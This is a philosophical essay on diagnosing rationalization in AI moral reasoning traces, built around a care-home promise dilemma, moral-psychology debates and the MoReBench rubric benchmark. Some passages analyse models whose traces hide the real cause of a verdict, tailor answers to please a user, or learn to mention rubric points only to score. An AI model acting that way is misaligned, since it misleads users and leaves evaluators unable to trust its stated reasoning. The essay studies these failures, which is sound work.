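Berker's most generous case for neuroscience applies quite directly to probes. Suppose a brain region that is active during some glaring logical mistake is also active when people have a certain moral intuition. Berker says that if they can see no connection between the mistake and the content of the intuition, they should keep the intuition and wait for finer-grained science. For example, they shouldn't give up the intuition against infanticide just because it shares a brain region with a fallacy. If they do find the same confusion in both, they should drop the intuition because of the confusion, not the scan. Similarly, if a probe trained on planted hints gave the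 care-home trace a high score, that would be a good reason to examine the trace more closely, but it would not show that the job offer is as irrelevant as a planted hint.

Greene replied in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he circulated as a work in progress. He grants that his argument needs a moral premise that science can't supply, but denies that the science therefore contributes nothing to it. For example, research suggests that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in capital cases. Concluding that these decisions are unfair also requires the premise that race ought to be irrelevant. But someone who already accepted that premise, and believed that juries in their state were fair, would learn something important from the research.

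Greene then makes the same sort of argument about the footbridge. He and his colleagues asked separate groups of people about different versions of the case:

| How the agent makes the stranger fall | Share who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch on the footbridge | 59% |
| Opens the trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

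Distance and touch seem to matter little, but approval nearly doubles when the agent doesn't use muscular force on the victim. Greene calls this factor "personal force". He says nearly everyone, deontologist or not, will agree that personal force is irrelevant to whether the killing is permissible, so he isn't begging the question by assuming that it's irrelevant.

On this narrow point Berker seems to agree. He writes that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters morally whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance, but he expects deontologists to deny that such a crude factor explains their verdicts. Experiments can help with that dispute because it is about causes. The table is good evidence that personal force has some effect on people's verdicts in these cases. It isn't the only influence. Greene's team also found that people distinguish between harming someone as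 a means and harming them as a side effect, a distinction many deontologists consider highly relevant.

The moral premise that both men accept supports only the modest conclusion that people's verdicts about these cases are "at least somewhat unreliable". If personal force is irrelevant, the pole case and the case with the trapdoor next to the victim should get the same verdict, but we can't tell from the figures of 33% and 59% which verdict is right. Greene can say that pushing makes people too reluctant to save the five, while a deontologist can say that using a switch makes killing seem more innocent than it is. To favour his own explanation, Greene needs a reason to distrust the automatic response in particular.

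Greene later offered an argument that doesn't require a list of irrelevant factors. Lott (2016) explains in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science* that, for Greene, automatic responses work well only where personal, cultural or evolutionary experience has shaped them. Greene argues that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they were reliable on unfamiliar problems, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning for those. One sign that a problem is unfamiliar, in his view, is that people disagree about what to do without apparently disagreeing about the non-moral facts.

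This sounds like a general norm for good reasoning, and the disagreement over the promise probably meets the condition. But Greene thinks judgements about rights and duties rest mainly on automatic responses, so in practice the rule favours consequentialists. If the second reader followed it, she would put less trust in her sense that the promise binds, but she would have less reason to doubt the thought that everyone might be better off if the father moved. She can reasonably object that such a rule isn't neutral between her and the first reader.

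Lott rejects this argument, and also the one Greene builds on incest. Greene suggests that people condemn all incest because of an aversion that evolved to prevent birth defects, so we ought not to condemn a couple who cannot have children together unless there is some other reason to. Lott replies that the origin of the aversion is irrelevant, because whether people should condemn the couple depends only on whether there are good grounds for doing so.

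Lott seems right that the origin of a view is irrelevant to whether incest is wrong, but it matters a great deal to whether the person who holds the view is rationalizing. It would matter even if a philosopher found an excellent argument against incest. However, anyone who accuses that person of rationalizing has to assume that disgust is a poor guide to wrongness, as does anyone who accuses the people Haidt interviewed.

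### When a cause is also a reason

The job offer is a harder case than personal force because many people think a job offer ought to affect the verdict. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander lists debates in which one person has much more at stake than the other, and asks who is more biased. In his examples, a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, a scientist and a tobacco executive debate whether cigarettes are dangerous, and King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel all the Jews from England.

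Alexander says that, by the dictionary definition, the more affected person should always be the biased one, but that it would be pretty bad to discount the Jew's opinion for that reason. Affected people may be more biased but also better informed, including about how a policy feels to those living under it, but Alexander doubts that this solves the problem. If the Jew's special knowledge is of how much he does not want to leave, counting it as information comes close to praising motivated reasoning. He concludes that it is easy to switch between trusting affected people less and trusting them more "without clear principles to guide us", and he expects most people to choose whichever suits their own side.

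Part of the difficulty comes from mixing factual and moral questions. Someone's stake in a factual question can distort their judgement but is hardly ever part of the answer. Whether cigarettes are dangerous, for example, doesn't depend on what the executive would lose if they were. On a moral question, a stake often distorts judgement and is also part of the answer. What the Jews would lose if the king expelled them bears heavily on whether he may do so. Evidence that a stake influenced a moral verdict therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that anything went wrong.

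The woman's career is a stake of this kind because it gives her a motive to leave and is also something she would sacrifice by keeping the promise. The second reader can say that a daughter who wants to leave is the last person to trust about the promise, while the first can say that she understands better than any outsider what keeping it would involve. Her father also has a lot at stake, but the model has heard only her side.

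The two readers might compromise by agreeing that the job offer is relevant but that the model gave it too much weight. This is probably the most sensible form of the second reader's charge. Suppose that over many repeated runs, adding the offer raises the share of "she may" verdicts from 40% to 70%. That difference measures the offer's influence. To say that 30 percentage points is too much, the readers would need to know how much a career should weigh against a promise, which is very nearly the question the woman asked.

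The definition could instead drop relevance. In a blog post, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe rationalization as involving a mismatch between the grounds someone offers for a belief and its real causes. The care-home trace cites the unforeseen demands of the illness and the father's safety, and never presents the job as a reason. If deleting the job offer reverses the verdict, the trace omits something that made the difference. Both readers can accept this whatever they think the job is worth. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes also detected roughly this kind of mismatch, since the traces they studied did not mention the hint.

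The two readers can establish such a mismatch together, but it isn't quite rationalization. A model might leave the job out because a woman agonising about her father may not want to read that her career decided the verdict. If the job is a good reason, the model reached its verdict for a good reason but didn't fully disclose it. A model that tailors its verdict to please her could also present the job openly as a legitimate interest, and there would be no mismatch. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that a person who is rationalizing is reasoning more to justify a favoured conclusion than to find the truth. That criterion is hard to apply to a trace that omits a cause without asking whether the cause was a reason.

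### Anderson on correcting moral bias

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about diagnosing moral bias. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how anyone can tell whether a change in a society's norms is progress "without begging the question in favor of our preferred answer". She proposes evaluating the process of change, because if a society changed its norms by learning something, that is a reason to believe the new norms are better. She says a society can learn in two ways, by reducing bias and through "experiments in living", in which people try a new arrangement and find out what it is like. She illustrates both with examples from the abolition of slavery.

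Anderson is especially concerned with the biases that come with social power, and she doubts that moral argument alone can correct them. Appeals to the Golden Rule settled little in the American debate over slavery, because the two sides disagreed about how to apply it. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she argues that societies are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help set up and interpret the experiments.

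This suggests a way to avoid Alexander's puzzle. An observer can ask whether everyone affected had a say, without deciding whether to trust affected people more or less. If slaveholders debated slavery only among themselves, the observer can call the process defective before forming a view about slavery. A reader could likewise criticise the care-home trace for relying entirely on the daughter's account.

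The proposal still needs assumptions about relevance, starting with who counts as an affected party. A defender of slavery could have agreed that everyone with a moral claim deserves a hearing but denied that enslaved people had such claims. Anderson's moral outlook may make the assumption about who counts look more neutral than it is. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes her approach to what people owe each other as broadly contractualist. Contractualists hold, roughly, that people must be able to justify moral principles to each other. For them, leaving somebody out of the discussion is already close to a moral mistake. A utilitarian might want to hear from the same people, but only because they know things that others don't.

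She also needs a reason to think that the slaveholder's stake distorts judgement while the enslaved person's stake gives insight. One possible reason is that slaveholders could go through life without finding out what slavery was like for the people they enslaved, whereas enslaved people had to understand their owners to survive. This explanation assumes that what slavery was like for enslaved people bears on whether it was permissible, but it doesn't assume that slavery is wrong.

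Experiments in living raise a further problem, because people have to agree on what counts as success. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour after slavery ended, and Anderson examines what people thought these experiments were testing. A planter who looked at sugar exports and a freed family who cared about controlling their own time could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same harvest. Anderson stresses that freed people's struggles over the terms of their work shaped how societies understood freedom. If she is right, people were still working out the standard of success during the experiments.

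These assumptions are much weaker than the verdict that slavery is wrong, and almost everybody today would grant them. Anderson's method can therefore work as she intends on many present-day questions. But when slavery was being debated, the two sides disagreed largely about whether enslaved people's experiences and objections counted, so the method would have seemed least neutral to the people whose bias it was meant to expose.

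It is also awkward to apply when an affected party can't take part, as with infants, animals and future generations. The woman's father may not be able to say what he thinks about moving. Whoever speaks for him will then have to choose between the wish he expressed years ago and what he seems to want now, and that choice could easily settle whether she may break the promise. The two readers might at least agree that the model should have asked how the father feels about moving now. That is a fair criticism of the trace, but a much weaker one than calling it a rationalization.

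### Causes that both sides reject

Dabbagh (2021) discusses the challenge to moral intuitions from framing effects, such as when people's verdicts depend on the order in which they read the dilemmas. Hardly anyone thinks that this order affects whether an act is permissible. Most people would also call a defendant's race or a formatting tag irrelevant, and Greene and Berker seem willing to say the same about pushing. In the care-home case, the irrelevant causes could include the woman's spelling and whether she mentions the job at the beginning or end of her message. What she hopes to hear is probably irrelevant too, as long as nothing else about her situation changes.

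A shared assumption can still be a moral one. The claim that race is irrelevant to guilt is a moral claim, and some courts in the past would have rejected it. Greene defended his premise about personal force by saying that nearly everyone accepts it. This makes the premise fair to use against those people, but it doesn't make it a psychological finding. A shared moral assumption is enough for a verdict-neutral test, because people can agree that spelling is irrelevant to a case without first deciding the case.

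Agreement that a cause is irrelevant can also disappear when people describe the cause more carefully. Berker notes that "up close and personal" sounds irrelevant, but that Greene's early experiments used something closer to "starting a new threat that seriously injures someone", which sounds much less irrelevant. Even the order in which people consider dilemmas isn't always irrelevant, because somebody who thinks hard about one may notice a consideration that applies to the next and reconsider their verdict.

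The larger limitation is that few real accusations involve causes of this sort. People accuse each other of being swayed by self-interest, loyalty, disgust, pity or a religious upbringing, and each of these has serious defenders who think it can help a person see what is right. Alexander thinks it is fair to point out a bias when doing so gives people surprising information, when someone can quantify the bias, or when a less biased source is available. His example is a drug company's study of its own drug, which other laboratories could run instead. He admits that on political questions people may disagree about which source is less biased.

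The two readers could still use what they agree on by moving the job offer from the top of the woman's message to the bottom and running the model again a few dozen times. If the verdict regularly changed, even the reader who liked the original conclusion would have to trust the trace less. If it didn't, the readers would have ruled out one bad cause, but they would still disagree about whether the job offer itself is another.

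## Standards of good moral reasoning that do not mention the verdict

The two readers of the care-home trace agree on too few irrelevant causes to settle their dispute. They might do better to agree first on what good moral judgement is in general, and then check whether the trace meets that standard. Philosophers have tried to write such standards so that they could test moral principles against the opinions of good judges. The test only works if "good judge" doesn't just mean "someone who accepts the right principles".

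### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls hoped to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts of interest by collecting the judgements of competent people and working out which principles would yield the same judgements. One reason to accept a principle would be that competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. This reasoning would be circular if competent judges were defined as people who apply the principle, so Rawls defined competence without mentioning what a judge decides in any case or which principles the judge holds.

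On Rawls's account, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows what a person of average intelligence knows about the world, and knows the facts of the case. The judge is also "reasonable" and has "sympathetic knowledge" of the interests in conflict.

The word "reasonable" could presuppose the verdict, since people often call a moral opinion unreasonable when they merely reject it. Rawls avoids this by defining a reasonable person with four tests: such a person uses ordinary standards of evidence, looks for reasons for and against each option, is always willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for their own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings. These are all norms of reasoning, and they apply equally to non-moral work such as tax inspection. Both readers of the trace could pass the tests, although Kelly's doubts about introspection suggest that neither would be good at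 detecting their own leanings.

"Sympathetic knowledge" has more moral content. It requires the judge to imagine what each interest means to the person who has it, and then appraise it as carefully as if it were the judge's own. Most people would accept this demand for impartiality, but the condition also treats a moral problem as a conflict of interests. The second reader may think that a promise binds even when keeping it serves nobody's interests. On that view, a judge who imagines what the father and daughter each stand to lose is attending to the wrong thing. Rawls partly accommodates her view, because he allows judges to rely on common-sense rules and gives "promises ought to be kept" as his example. The condition also covers only human interests, which a defender of animals would not consider neutral.

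Competent people can still judge badly, so Rawls adds seven conditions on the judgements themselves. He calls the ones that pass "considered judgements".

| A considered judgement must | What the condition takes for granted |
|---|---|
| have no foreseeable consequences for the judge, such as punishment | Fear distorts judgement |
| bring the judge no immediate personal gain | A personal stake distorts more than it informs |
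| concern a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar and fairly easy one | Moral questions are about competing interests |
| follow a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair hearing for all concerned | Some view of which facts are relevant and who is "concerned" |
| feel certain to the judge | Confident judgements are more worth studying than hesitant ones |
| match what competent judges decide in similar cases | Some view of which cases are similar |
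| not come from consciously applying ethical principles | People can judge well without a theory |

None of these conditions specifies a verdict, but several involve assumptions about what is relevant. The ban on personal gain also assumes an answer to Alexander's puzzle about whether to trust people with more at stake. It stops the woman from judging her own case, although she and her father both get a hearing. A language model has no job to gain, but if its training rewarded answers that users liked, it is unclear whether that should count as a kind of gain.

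The biggest obstacle to using Rawls's standard on a contested question is that it requires competent judges to agree. In his example, a third of them decide a type of case one way, a third decide it the opposite way, and the rest don't know, so none of their judgements counts as considered. If competent people split like this over promises such as the woman's, neither verdict qualifies, and the standard can't help the readers.

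Rawls's defenders see the reliance on agreement as a strength. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused him of subjectivism. O'Neil replies in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that Rawls relies only on judgements that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such, and that everyone must appeal to a moral consensus at some point. That may be a good defence of a method for finding principles, but accusations of rationalization mostly arise where there is no consensus.

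Rawls was not trying to detect rationalization. A considered judgement, as he describes it, contains no reasons and only states a preference in view of the facts. He calls the actual causes of judgements irrelevant to his method. When a well-supported principle conflicts with a judgement and people decide on reflection that the judgement is wrong, Rawls thinks it desirable, though not essential, to find that a factual mistake or a narrow bias caused it. By then people have already rejected the judgement, so the bias explains an error they found by other means. The second reader reasons in the same order when she decides that the woman must keep her promise and then looks for the cause of the model's error.

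### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer, an imaginary perfect judge, would approve of it. Philosophers had used impartial viewpoints to justify moral principles long before Firth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives Adam Smith's impartial spectator and Kant's categorical imperative procedure as examples.

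Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. The observer has no interests or emotions directed at particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being.

The main objection to theories like this is that they are circular. A theory that describes the observer as fair or good uses the moral ideas it is supposed to explain. Firth tries to avoid this by using psychological terms, such as "disinterested" and "dispassionate", instead of "fair".

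Critics can then ask why he picked those traits. If he picked them because observers who have them would reach the right verdicts, he has used the verdicts to choose the observer. If he picked them because people regard them as marks of a good moral judge, he is relying on a moral opinion about how to judge. Someone who thinks a daughter's love helps her see what she owes her father won't accept a dispassionate observer as ideal.

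The charge is serious for a theory of what "right" means, but less so for a verdict-neutral test, because a person can believe that good judges are dispassionate without knowing what such a judge would say about the promise. The practical difficulty is worse, because nobody can consult the observer and each reader will probably imagine one who agrees with them.

### How *MoReBench* scores a trace

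Researchers who evaluate language models need something they can actually apply. One solution is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular case. Each *MoReBench* case has its own rubric, with between 20 and 49 criteria. In about 59% of the cases the model advises a person, and in the rest an AI system has to make the decision itself. The experts sorted their criteria into five dimensions:

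- **Identifying** (39%): finding the relevant considerations and stating any assumptions.
- **Clear process** (13%): reasoning in a systematic and well-supported way.
- **Logical process** (24%): explaining how the considerations bear on each other and on the conclusion.
- **Helpful outcome** (16%): clarifying the available options and what they involve.
- **Harmless outcome** (8%): not giving illegal or harmful advice.

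A criterion has a weight of +3 if an answer that fails it is fundamentally flawed, and −3 if it describes an error that makes the answer actively harmful or deeply unethical, or invalidates its reasoning. Fewer than one in ten criteria have a negative weight. A trace's score is roughly the weighted share of criteria on which it earns credit, either for having a good feature or for avoiding a bad one.

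The experts had instructions to be "as theory-neutral as possible" and to choose criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. A second expert then reviewed each rubric, adding and editing criteria, with instructions to remove any that assumed a claim a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject.

The models in the study were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations. On average they satisfied about 81% of the criteria for harmless outcomes, 48% of those for logical process, and between 50% and 54% of those for each of the other three dimensions. The best score for logical process was 65%. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones from the same company, and the scores barely correlated with results on mathematics and coding tests.

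The figures come from 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to current systems. But one explanation the researchers suggest for the weak effect of size is still relevant. Larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a rubric can only credit what is written.

A smaller experiment gives some reason to think the rubrics measure the quality of reasoning. Six experts each wrote deliberately poor, middling and good reasoning for the same conclusion, and scores differed significantly across the three levels.

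### Where the verdict can get back in

A verdict can most obviously enter a rubric through the outcome dimensions, since the instructions for *MoReBench* allow a helpful-outcome criterion to specify the answer the reasoning should reach. This is expected mostly where an AI makes the decision, or where all reasonable arguments lead the same way. If a rubric takes a clear stance, the reviewer has to consider whether it neglects the other side. One example in the instructions is a parent deciding whether to tolerate the other parent's occasional punishment of their child. Reviewers are encouraged to think about both sides, but they ultimately decide whether the rubric should condemn such punishment outright.

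The choice of considerations can also favour a verdict, though less visibly. One *MoReBench* case involves a Himalayan expedition whose strongest climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The team must turn back or push on to collect medical data it may never get another chance to gather. The rubric looks fairly balanced, giving about as much weight to reasons for pushing on, such as the value of the research, as to reasons for turning back, such as the burden on the team if Alex gets worse.

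However, none of its 20 criteria concerns what Alex wants, or whether a climber who is already confused can agree to the risk. Someone who thinks consent is central would say the list omits the most important consideration. The rubric also gives −3 to any answer claiming that one option is universally correct. That is sensible if the case is a close call, but someone who believes that nobody may ever risk a colleague's life for research would lose points just for stating that view.

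Zhu and Lazar had models write their own lists of criteria, instructing them not to name or rely on explicit moral theories. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' criteria. Four much smaller models covered almost as much, 81% to 86%, but their own answers to the dilemmas scored only 53.5 to 58.4 out of 100 against the same criteria, so listing the considerations that bear on a case seems much easier than using them.

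Many of the points that appeared only in the models' lists were about how to reason. The largest group (2,559) concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Only 397 concerned duties, rights or autonomy. General criteria about how to reason are less likely to favour a verdict, but Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of them may not count as substantive moral considerations.

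Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the experts' criteria against the rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. A second model reviewed the proposed changes, and the two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. In a case about a patient who is reluctant to take medication, one original criterion required the answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. That point supports taking the medication, so an answer that supports the patient's reluctance has little reason to raise it. The new version covers the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

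The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 with the rewritten criteria. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original benchmark scored the models too low, and they are probably right about many of the criteria. But the rewritten rubric is also worse at separating good reasoners from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A criterion that fits every good argument for either verdict may be so general that almost any thoughtful-sounding text will meet it.

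The rewriting also dealt only with generality. Zhu and Lazar told the models to stay neutral between moral theories, but their check on the criteria didn't test whether the experts or the models were neutral.

### One rubric for two opposite traces

A mirror image of the care-home trace would end in the opposite verdict. It would open with the claim that she may break the promise, because neither of them foresaw how much care he would need and a good home might keep him safer. The next points would be that he relied on her word and can no longer release her from it, and that people ask for such promises because they fear what will happen once caring for them becomes hard. The conclusion would be that she must keep the promise.

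Here is a short rubric in the style of *MoReBench*, made up for this example:

| Criterion | Weight | Both traces |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the father relied on the promise and can't now release her | +3 | Meet it |
| Considers how his need for care has changed | +2 | Meet it |
| Considers what he wants now | +3 | Miss it |
| Considers what she would lose by turning down the job | +2 | Miss it |
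| Explains why some considerations outweigh others | +3 | Meet it |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | +3 | Meet it |
| Claims that one answer is right for every family in this position | −3 | Avoid it |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 19, and each trace scores 14, or 74%. Traces with opposite verdicts can therefore score equally well. The rubric also lets the two readers agree on a flaw, since both traces ignore what the father wants now.

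Suppose someone adds a criterion that deducts 3 points from any answer that recommends breaking a promise to a person who can't consent. The original trace drops to 64% and the mirror image rises to 77%. This criterion contains a verdict. If they instead add 3 points for explaining that people ask for such promises because they fear what will happen once caring for them becomes hard, the scores again become 64% and 77%, even though this criterion recommends nothing. A reviewer might remove it because it belongs to one line of argument, or keep it as an insight any good answer should include. The reviewer's own opinion about the promise could easily influence that choice.

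*MoReBench* found nearly equal average scores when experts argued for opposite conclusions, but this is limited evidence that its rubrics are neutral. If one rubric favoured keeping a promise and another favoured breaking a confidence, their biases would tend to cancel out in the average across cases. Comparing the scores of the two opposing arguments within each case would better test whether individual rubrics favour one conclusion.

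### Good text from another process

Even a perfectly balanced rubric scores only the text. A model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding, which *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) calls the *facsimile problem*. The paper distinguishes moral *performance*, producing morally appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) explains that the architecture of language models does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express.

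A model that has only learned what good answers to familiar dilemmas look like may fail on an unfamiliar one. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, according to an article from UAB, one co-author's university. The article gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision where this would matter. The definition of competence still relies on an assumption about relevance, because a tester has to decide which considerations are "morally relevant" before checking whether the model used them.

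A facsimile needn't be a rationalization. Suppose the model has learned from thousands of advice columns in which a guilty relative gets some sympathy, a few doubts and finally reassurance. It writes the care-home trace by following that pattern, and would have written much the same if the woman had dreaded the job. The trace would misrepresent how the model reached its answer, but nothing in the woman's message would have made the model favour a conclusion.

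Conversely, a model might really work through the considerations, with each step affecting the next, but stop as soon as it has a respectable case for what she wants to hear. That would be rationalization by a process that closely resembles human reasoning. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests designed to expose facsimiles, such as challenging a model to defend its argument, but passing them would not rule out this second fault.

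A skilled rationalization can therefore score as well as honest reasoning. If one model weighs the woman's question fairly, and another picks the answer she hopes for and then writes the same words, both traces must get the same score on any rubric. Clumsy rationalizations are easier to catch. Dana's reasons for keeping the $20 would score badly on almost any rubric, because she never considers what the mistake costs the man who sold her the paper. A low score is therefore some evidence that something went wrong, especially if the reasoning ignored considerations against the favoured answer, but a high score is only weak evidence that the reasoning was honest.

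A high score would be even weaker evidence if developers trained models on the rubrics, which *MoReBench* suggests as future work. A model trained this way could learn to mention the father's reliance on the promise because mentioning it earns points, whether or not that reliance could have changed the verdict.

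## Consistency as a test

People can always dispute a rubric's list of considerations. A consistency test looks harder to dispute, because the checker compares a reasoner's statements with each other and doesn't seem to need any moral views to do so. In the care-home case, the checker can look for conflicts in several places.

### Where the conflicts could be

The trace includes an early claim that the woman must keep her promise and ends with the claim that she may break it. These claims can't both be true, but there is no contradiction if the first was dropped before the second was made. The reader has to work out which claims still stand at the end. The opening point about the father's reliance is never withdrawn, but it is compatible with the conclusion, since his reliance could count heavily and still be outweighed. Only a stronger claim, such as that the promise binds *without exception*,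 would contradict the final answer if it were still in place.

Strong reasons on opposite sides aren't a contradiction either. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied Paris who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. He felt strongly about both and couldn't do both, but neither feeling was a mistake he needed to correct. A trace may likewise go back and forth between the promise and the father's safety because there are strong reasons on both sides.

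A stated principle can also conflict with verdicts on other cases. Suppose someone asks the model for the principle behind its answer, and the reply is that a promise lapses once keeping it requires far more than either party foresaw. The next question is about a man who promised his dying brother that he would look after the brother's dog, which now needs expensive daily treatment that neither brother foresaw. If the reply is that the man must keep his promise, it contradicts the stated principle.

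Without a stated principle, the conflict is harder to establish. It could be true both that the woman may break her promise and that the man must keep his, because the promises are different. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar would call the two verdicts *practically* inconsistent if the cases are relevantly similar. As Paulo explains the idea, two responses to similar cases are practically inconsistent if they would lead to incompatible actions were the cases identical. Deciding whether the cases are similar in the ways that matter morally therefore takes a relevance assumption. The first reader might say that a good home could be best for the father, whereas giving up the dog would probably mean putting it down.

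In its reply to the woman, the model may give a different argument from the one in its trace. The trace relies on the father's need for safe care, but the model might tell her that she would come to resent him if she stayed. Although the two arguments are compatible, anyone who saw only the reply would be assessing an argument that appears nowhere in the trace.

### Consistent rationalizers

The philosopher Sharon Street writes about "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are bizarre but fit together without conflict. One is a Caligula who aims to make people suffer as much as possible. Street thinks that a person's reasons for acting depend on what follows from their own values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she accepts that this Caligula would have reasons to torture people for fun.

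Some Kantian philosophers deny that Caligula could be coherent. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must, to be coherent, also value humanity in themselves and in others. If she is right, a consistency test could expose Caligula's incoherence. But critics object that her argument tacitly assumes that humanity has value, which would give the test a moral premise. The test would also reveal little about the two readers, since both can value the humanity of the father and the daughter. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, requires people to reason from principles that everyone could share, but she accepts that many moral questions would still need further argument.

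Caligula isn't rationalizing, since he openly acts on what he values. But someone who wants a particular verdict can become just as coherent by adjusting everything else to fit it. Suppose a friend of the woman is determined to conclude that she may go. When asked for a principle, he says that unforeseen demands cancel a promise. If someone brings up the dog, he can say that the man may give up the dog too, or that the principle covers only promises about where somebody lives. If someone then mentions a promise never to sell the family farm, which has become ruinously expensive to run, he can add another exception. Any finite list of verdicts fits some principle, so he can remove every conflict this way without ever having to give up the verdict he wants.

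The natural objection is that his exceptions are arbitrary. Another of Street's eccentrics, a man imagined by Derek Parfit, helps show what this objection assumes. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Most people find this absurd, but his preferences don't contradict each other.

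Street makes the man seem less absurd by filling in the details. Her version, Indy, goes through a regular psychological cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a monk walking on hot coals. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that Indy may just want to avoid suffering, which he happens to escape on Tuesdays. The post tests this with a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, when he has been tricked into thinking it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the Tuesday, he is still just as irrational, according to the post.

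That last judgement rests on the conviction that the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony. It doesn't rest on consistency, because the man who chooses the Tuesday is perfectly consistent. Similarly, a critic who calls the friend's exceptions arbitrary has to assume that it makes no moral difference whether a promise concerns a home, a dog or a farm. This assumption may be reasonable, but it is also about relevance.

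The choice offered to Indy also suggests a better way to test the friend. Two motives can lead to the same choice in every ordinary case but to different choices in an unusual one. Someone who suspects a hidden motive should look for a case where the choices differ instead of asking for more examples of the stated principle. The swap test, which changes what the woman hopes to hear, is one attempt to do this.

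### Inconsistency in the middle of a change of mind

Campbell and Kumar think people often improve their moral views by noticing that they have responded differently to similar cases. They illustrate this with a true story from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. The family began to nurse him, but the mother came to think they must hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the whole family if they discovered him. Her son Marius, who had grown close to Jan, asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if Marius himself were at their door. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and the family decided to do everything they could to save Jan.

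On Paulo's account, people respond quickly to each case, then notice that they have responded differently to cases that look alike. The conflict is uncomfortable, so they want to resolve it. They can revise whichever response seems less tenable, or propose a relevant difference between the cases and test it on a new one. Peter Singer's argument about famine works this way. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a pond in front of them even if it ruins their clothes, but not that they must give up luxuries to save a starving child abroad. If someone suggests that the cases differ because many other people could help the starving child, Singer adds idle bystanders at the pond and asks whether the duty to rescue disappears.

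Marius's mother would have failed a consistency test while she was reconsidering. People usually report their moral views after resolving the conflicts among them, but a reasoning trace may include the process of resolving them. Suppose a model commits to one rule in its trace, then considers a case the rule handles badly and gives a verdict the rule forbids. This could be a careless rationalization, or an honest change of mind in which the model never went back to correct the rule.

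Even this model case of reconsideration can be read the opposite way. Marius chose the comparison, and he was already attached to Jan. He could instead have asked his mother to imagine the Nazis shooting her neighbours' children because of a stranger. Someone who thinks the family should have surrendered Jan could say that Marius used her love for her son to overpower a sound judgement. Paulo notes that if the case falls under the maxim "protect your family", handing Jan over might have been right. Noticing an inconsistency starts with picking a comparison, and someone who wants a certain verdict can pick one that favours it.

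Some inconsistency is probably noise. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* reports that the order in which people read dilemmas affects the judgments of even professional philosophers. The study *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* found that they do, and that the extra time participants spent checking other people's consistency accounted for only a fraction of the difference. The second reader may therefore be right about every conflict she finds in the model's answers and still miss similar ones in her own views about promises.

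### Which belief to give up

The mother could have restored consistency just as completely in the other direction, by saying that a family in Oslo ought to surrender Marius too, much as she loved him.

The same is true if the model's reasoning includes the rule that promises like the woman's bind without exception but ends with the verdict that she may break hers. The first reader will want to drop the rule as too strict, and the second will want to drop the verdict. One could also keep both by arguing that the rule doesn't cover this promise, perhaps because the father only meant to rule out a bad home. Logic rules out the combination as stated, but it doesn't determine which repair is right.

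To follow Campbell and Kumar's advice to revise the less tenable response, a person needs some way to tell which response that is. Street has a similar rule for conflicts between a person's judgements. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains it with Street's example of someone who thinks she should eat a bowl of chili and also lead a long, healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgement about health takes priority because it is more deeply held, meaning that it supports and is supported by many other things she thinks she has reason to do.

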